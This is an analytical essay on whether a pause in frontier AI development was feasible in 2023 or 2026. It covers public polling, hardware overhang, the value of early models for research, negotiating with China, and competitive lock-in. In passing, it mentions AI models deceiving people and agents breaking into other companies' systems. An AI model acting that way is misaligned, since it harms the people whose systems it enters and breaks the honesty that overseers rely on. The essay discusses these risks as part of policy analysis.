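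Public support for a pause had not faded by 2025. That summer, 67 per cent of Americans favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place, and 16 per cent opposed it, according to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for such policies, found that just under two thirds wanted an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. In December, *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

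Later polls mostly asked about the speed of AI development. In February 2026, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64 per cent thought so in September and 8 per cent thought it too slow, with 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans answering "too quickly". These answers do not show support for a halt. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans want to slow development "but not stop it".

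The survey questions differ too much to show a precise trend, and people can favour a pause in a survey without letting the issue decide their vote. Still, most Americans would probably have tolerated a pause at any point in these years. Public opinion made a pause easier to defend in 2023, but it doesn't make 2023 a better opportunity for one than 2026.

### Whether a pause would have backfired

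In September 2023, researchers and campaigners, most of whom thought AI was dangerous, debated on the Effective Altruism Forum whether to pause its development. According to *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. Many participants had signed the letter as a compromise. Some preferred to pause just before AI became dangerous, for as long as the West's lead allowed. Others wanted to pause until a regulator was ready, or to stop altogether.

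The main technical worry about a pause was hardware overhang. Chips keep improving during a pause and companies may keep buying them, so when the pause ends, developers can suddenly train much larger models. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, calculated that if the price-performance of chips doubles every two and a half years, it improves 16-fold in ten years. Researchers find gradual progress easier to handle than a sudden jump because they can correct one generation of models before the next arrives.

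The effect would have been small for a six-month pause. At Belrose's rate, the improvement over six months would have been about 15 per cent. Developers would also have bought more chips, but even if training compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the increase available at the end of the pause would have been about 2.2-fold. Google's largest Gemini model used slightly more than 2.2 times GPT-4's training compute without any pause.

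Methods would also have improved during a pause. At the later estimate of a sixfold saving in compute each year, compute and methods together would have produced a jump of about 5.5-fold after six months. GPT-4's training run was eight times the size of PaLM's, before counting any gain from methods. The overhang argument is therefore weak against the letter's six-month pause and much stronger against a halt of several years that ends all at once.

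Evidence from other industries is limited. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for comparable jumps elsewhere and found none. A reader objected on the AI Impacts blog that AI may be different because its bottleneck might be compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses. A long halt would therefore need to end gradually or include limits on chips. Belrose pointed out that the pause proposals of 2023 mostly ignored chip development, though MIRI's later draft treaty restricts it.

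Belrose also expected the least careful researchers to move to countries without a pause, or to use data centres there remotely. That could happen over several years, but not easily in six months. Developers outside the United States were far behind in 2023, and anyone starting over would have needed many thousands of chips and a data centre to house them. The objection is a good reason to include other countries in a long halt, as the draft treaty does.

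Alexander was sceptical of a halt but did not think China's likely refusal was a reason to avoid negotiating. A government can open talks and refuse to sign unless enough others do. The United States would have given up very little by holding talks in 2023.

### Whether the models of 2023 were too weak to learn from

Even a pause that does no harm is pointless if nobody can use the time. Amodei argued in September 2026 that a pause in 2023 would have had this problem because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying the danger in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models, by contrast, an "almost endless gold mine of insight". Belrose had made a similar argument in 2023, warning that a pause would force researchers to test their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models.

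Amodei is right that some of the most important research was impossible in 2023. For example, nobody could study a group of agents that broke into other companies' systems, because no such agents existed yet. But researchers had plenty of other work to do. The few Alexander asked told him they were still busy studying GPT-4, though he wanted a broader survey.

The comparison with bacteria also understates what researchers learned from early models. Belrose credited OpenAI and Anthropic with showing that human feedback could turn hard-to-control language models into helpful assistants. Belrose also thought Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model correct its answers according to written principles, was promising for much stronger models. All this work used models no stronger than GPT-4.

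Much of the other work did not depend on the models. Legislators could have written rules, and engineers could have started on the monitoring devices that inspectors still lacked in late 2025. Six months would not have been enough to finish either job. Grace adds that, given extra time, relations between governments can improve or worsen and public opinion can shift quickly, as it did when Covid-19 spread in February 2020.

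A better version of Amodei's argument is that a country can delay only so long before its rivals catch up, so it should save any pause for when models are dangerous enough to be worth studying. Grace considered this plausible in 2022, and several participants in the 2023 debate agreed. But the American lead over China shrank even without a pause. A six-month pause would have fitted comfortably within that lead in 2023, but could use up all of it now.

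### Pausing first and negotiating with China

Despite the smaller lead, Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, wants American companies to pause now while the government negotiates, partly to show China that they are serious. He does not expect researchers to learn within a year or two how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI's help, so he thinks a delay that fits within the American lead would be too short. If the talks failed, he would also want the United States to look for ways to slow China down.

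Under the payoffs at the start, pausing first could make sense. If the United States thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that China will stop, continuing is worth 1.6 and stopping only 1.2. But if stopping first raises that chance above 40 per cent, stopping is worth more than 1.6 and becomes the better choice. The United States also risks less than in the table if it can resume quickly when China refuses to stop.

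The plan depends on whether Chinese leaders would see the pause as proof that the Americans are afraid of what they are building or as a chance to catch up. China's recent warnings about losing control of AI make the first interpretation more plausible than it was in 2023, but China has not said how it would respond. The United States would not have to go first. Grace pointed out that if Americans would slow down were it not for China, then China is well placed to propose that both countries do so.

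A more immediate problem is that Lifland needs a government that wants to negotiate. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage. Amodei also opposes a pause. But if Lifland is right about the time needed, Amodei's smaller delays would also have to lead to an agreement with China.

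### Whether the race became locked in

Competitive lock-in means nobody can stop, whatever each party would prefer. Some of its expected effects did occur. Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their promises to pause, and both kept spending heavily while asking for a slowdown. The financial stakes also extend well beyond the companies. Axios reported in July 2026 that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that a third of the country's wealth was in those shares. A politician who ordered a halt would have to explain the losses to savers.

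But support inside the companies for slowing down grew along with investment. Several founders and chief scientists signed the 2026 statement on pacing, OpenAI helped with its wording, and Sam Altman told White House officials that development needed to slow. Self-interest may explain part of this support. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

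OpenAI and Anthropic also accepted some delays in 2026, mostly of a few weeks. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or a large part of its lead to keep to its mission, a claim outsiders cannot easily check. These delays are too small to show that a company could stop altogether, but they are evidence that competition leaves it some room to slow down.

The US government faced even less of an obstacle when it ordered Anthropic to withdraw its two models. A country whose government can do that is not strictly locked in. The United States and China together might still be, since neither controls the other's developers, but nobody has tested this by proposing a joint limit.

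The parties were locked in only if they also wanted to stop. Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, Trump opposed slowing down, and Amodei wanted limits but not a halt. The simplest explanation for continued development is that most of the people able to stop it did not want to. Karpf argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable.

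### What a failed request can prove

In the first table of payoffs, everyone stopping and everyone continuing are both stable outcomes. A developer that expects the others to continue will continue too, even if it would have preferred that they all stop. Seeing everyone continue therefore shows only that nobody gave them enough reason to expect one another to stop. It doesn't show whether they could have stopped together.

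The failure of the 2023 letter is weak evidence that a pause was impossible, because the letter was unlikely to succeed even if a pause was possible. Suppose someone thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a determined effort could have produced a pause. A two-page letter with no inspector or government sponsor might have had a 5 per cent chance of succeeding if a pause was possible, and no chance if it wasn't. After the letter failed, that person should lower their estimate only to about 49 per cent.

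People often go years without trying things that turn out to be possible. Grace gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace also lists valuable technologies that countries have held back out of caution, such as human cloning and some genetic engineering. These cases show that restraint is fairly common, but not that it would work for AI, which has more commercial and military potential than cloning ever did.

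Grace also guessed, admitting to little evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant AI company leaders would produce a decent slowdown. Three of those leaders signed the extinction-risk statement in 2023 and kept building larger models, which counts against that guess.

A real test of whether a collective halt was within reach would require a government to offer all the leading developers the same limit, with a starting date, inspectors and a penalty for breaking it. If they refused even though each knew the limit would bind the others too, that would be good evidence that a halt was out of reach. No government made such an offer between 2023 and late 2026.
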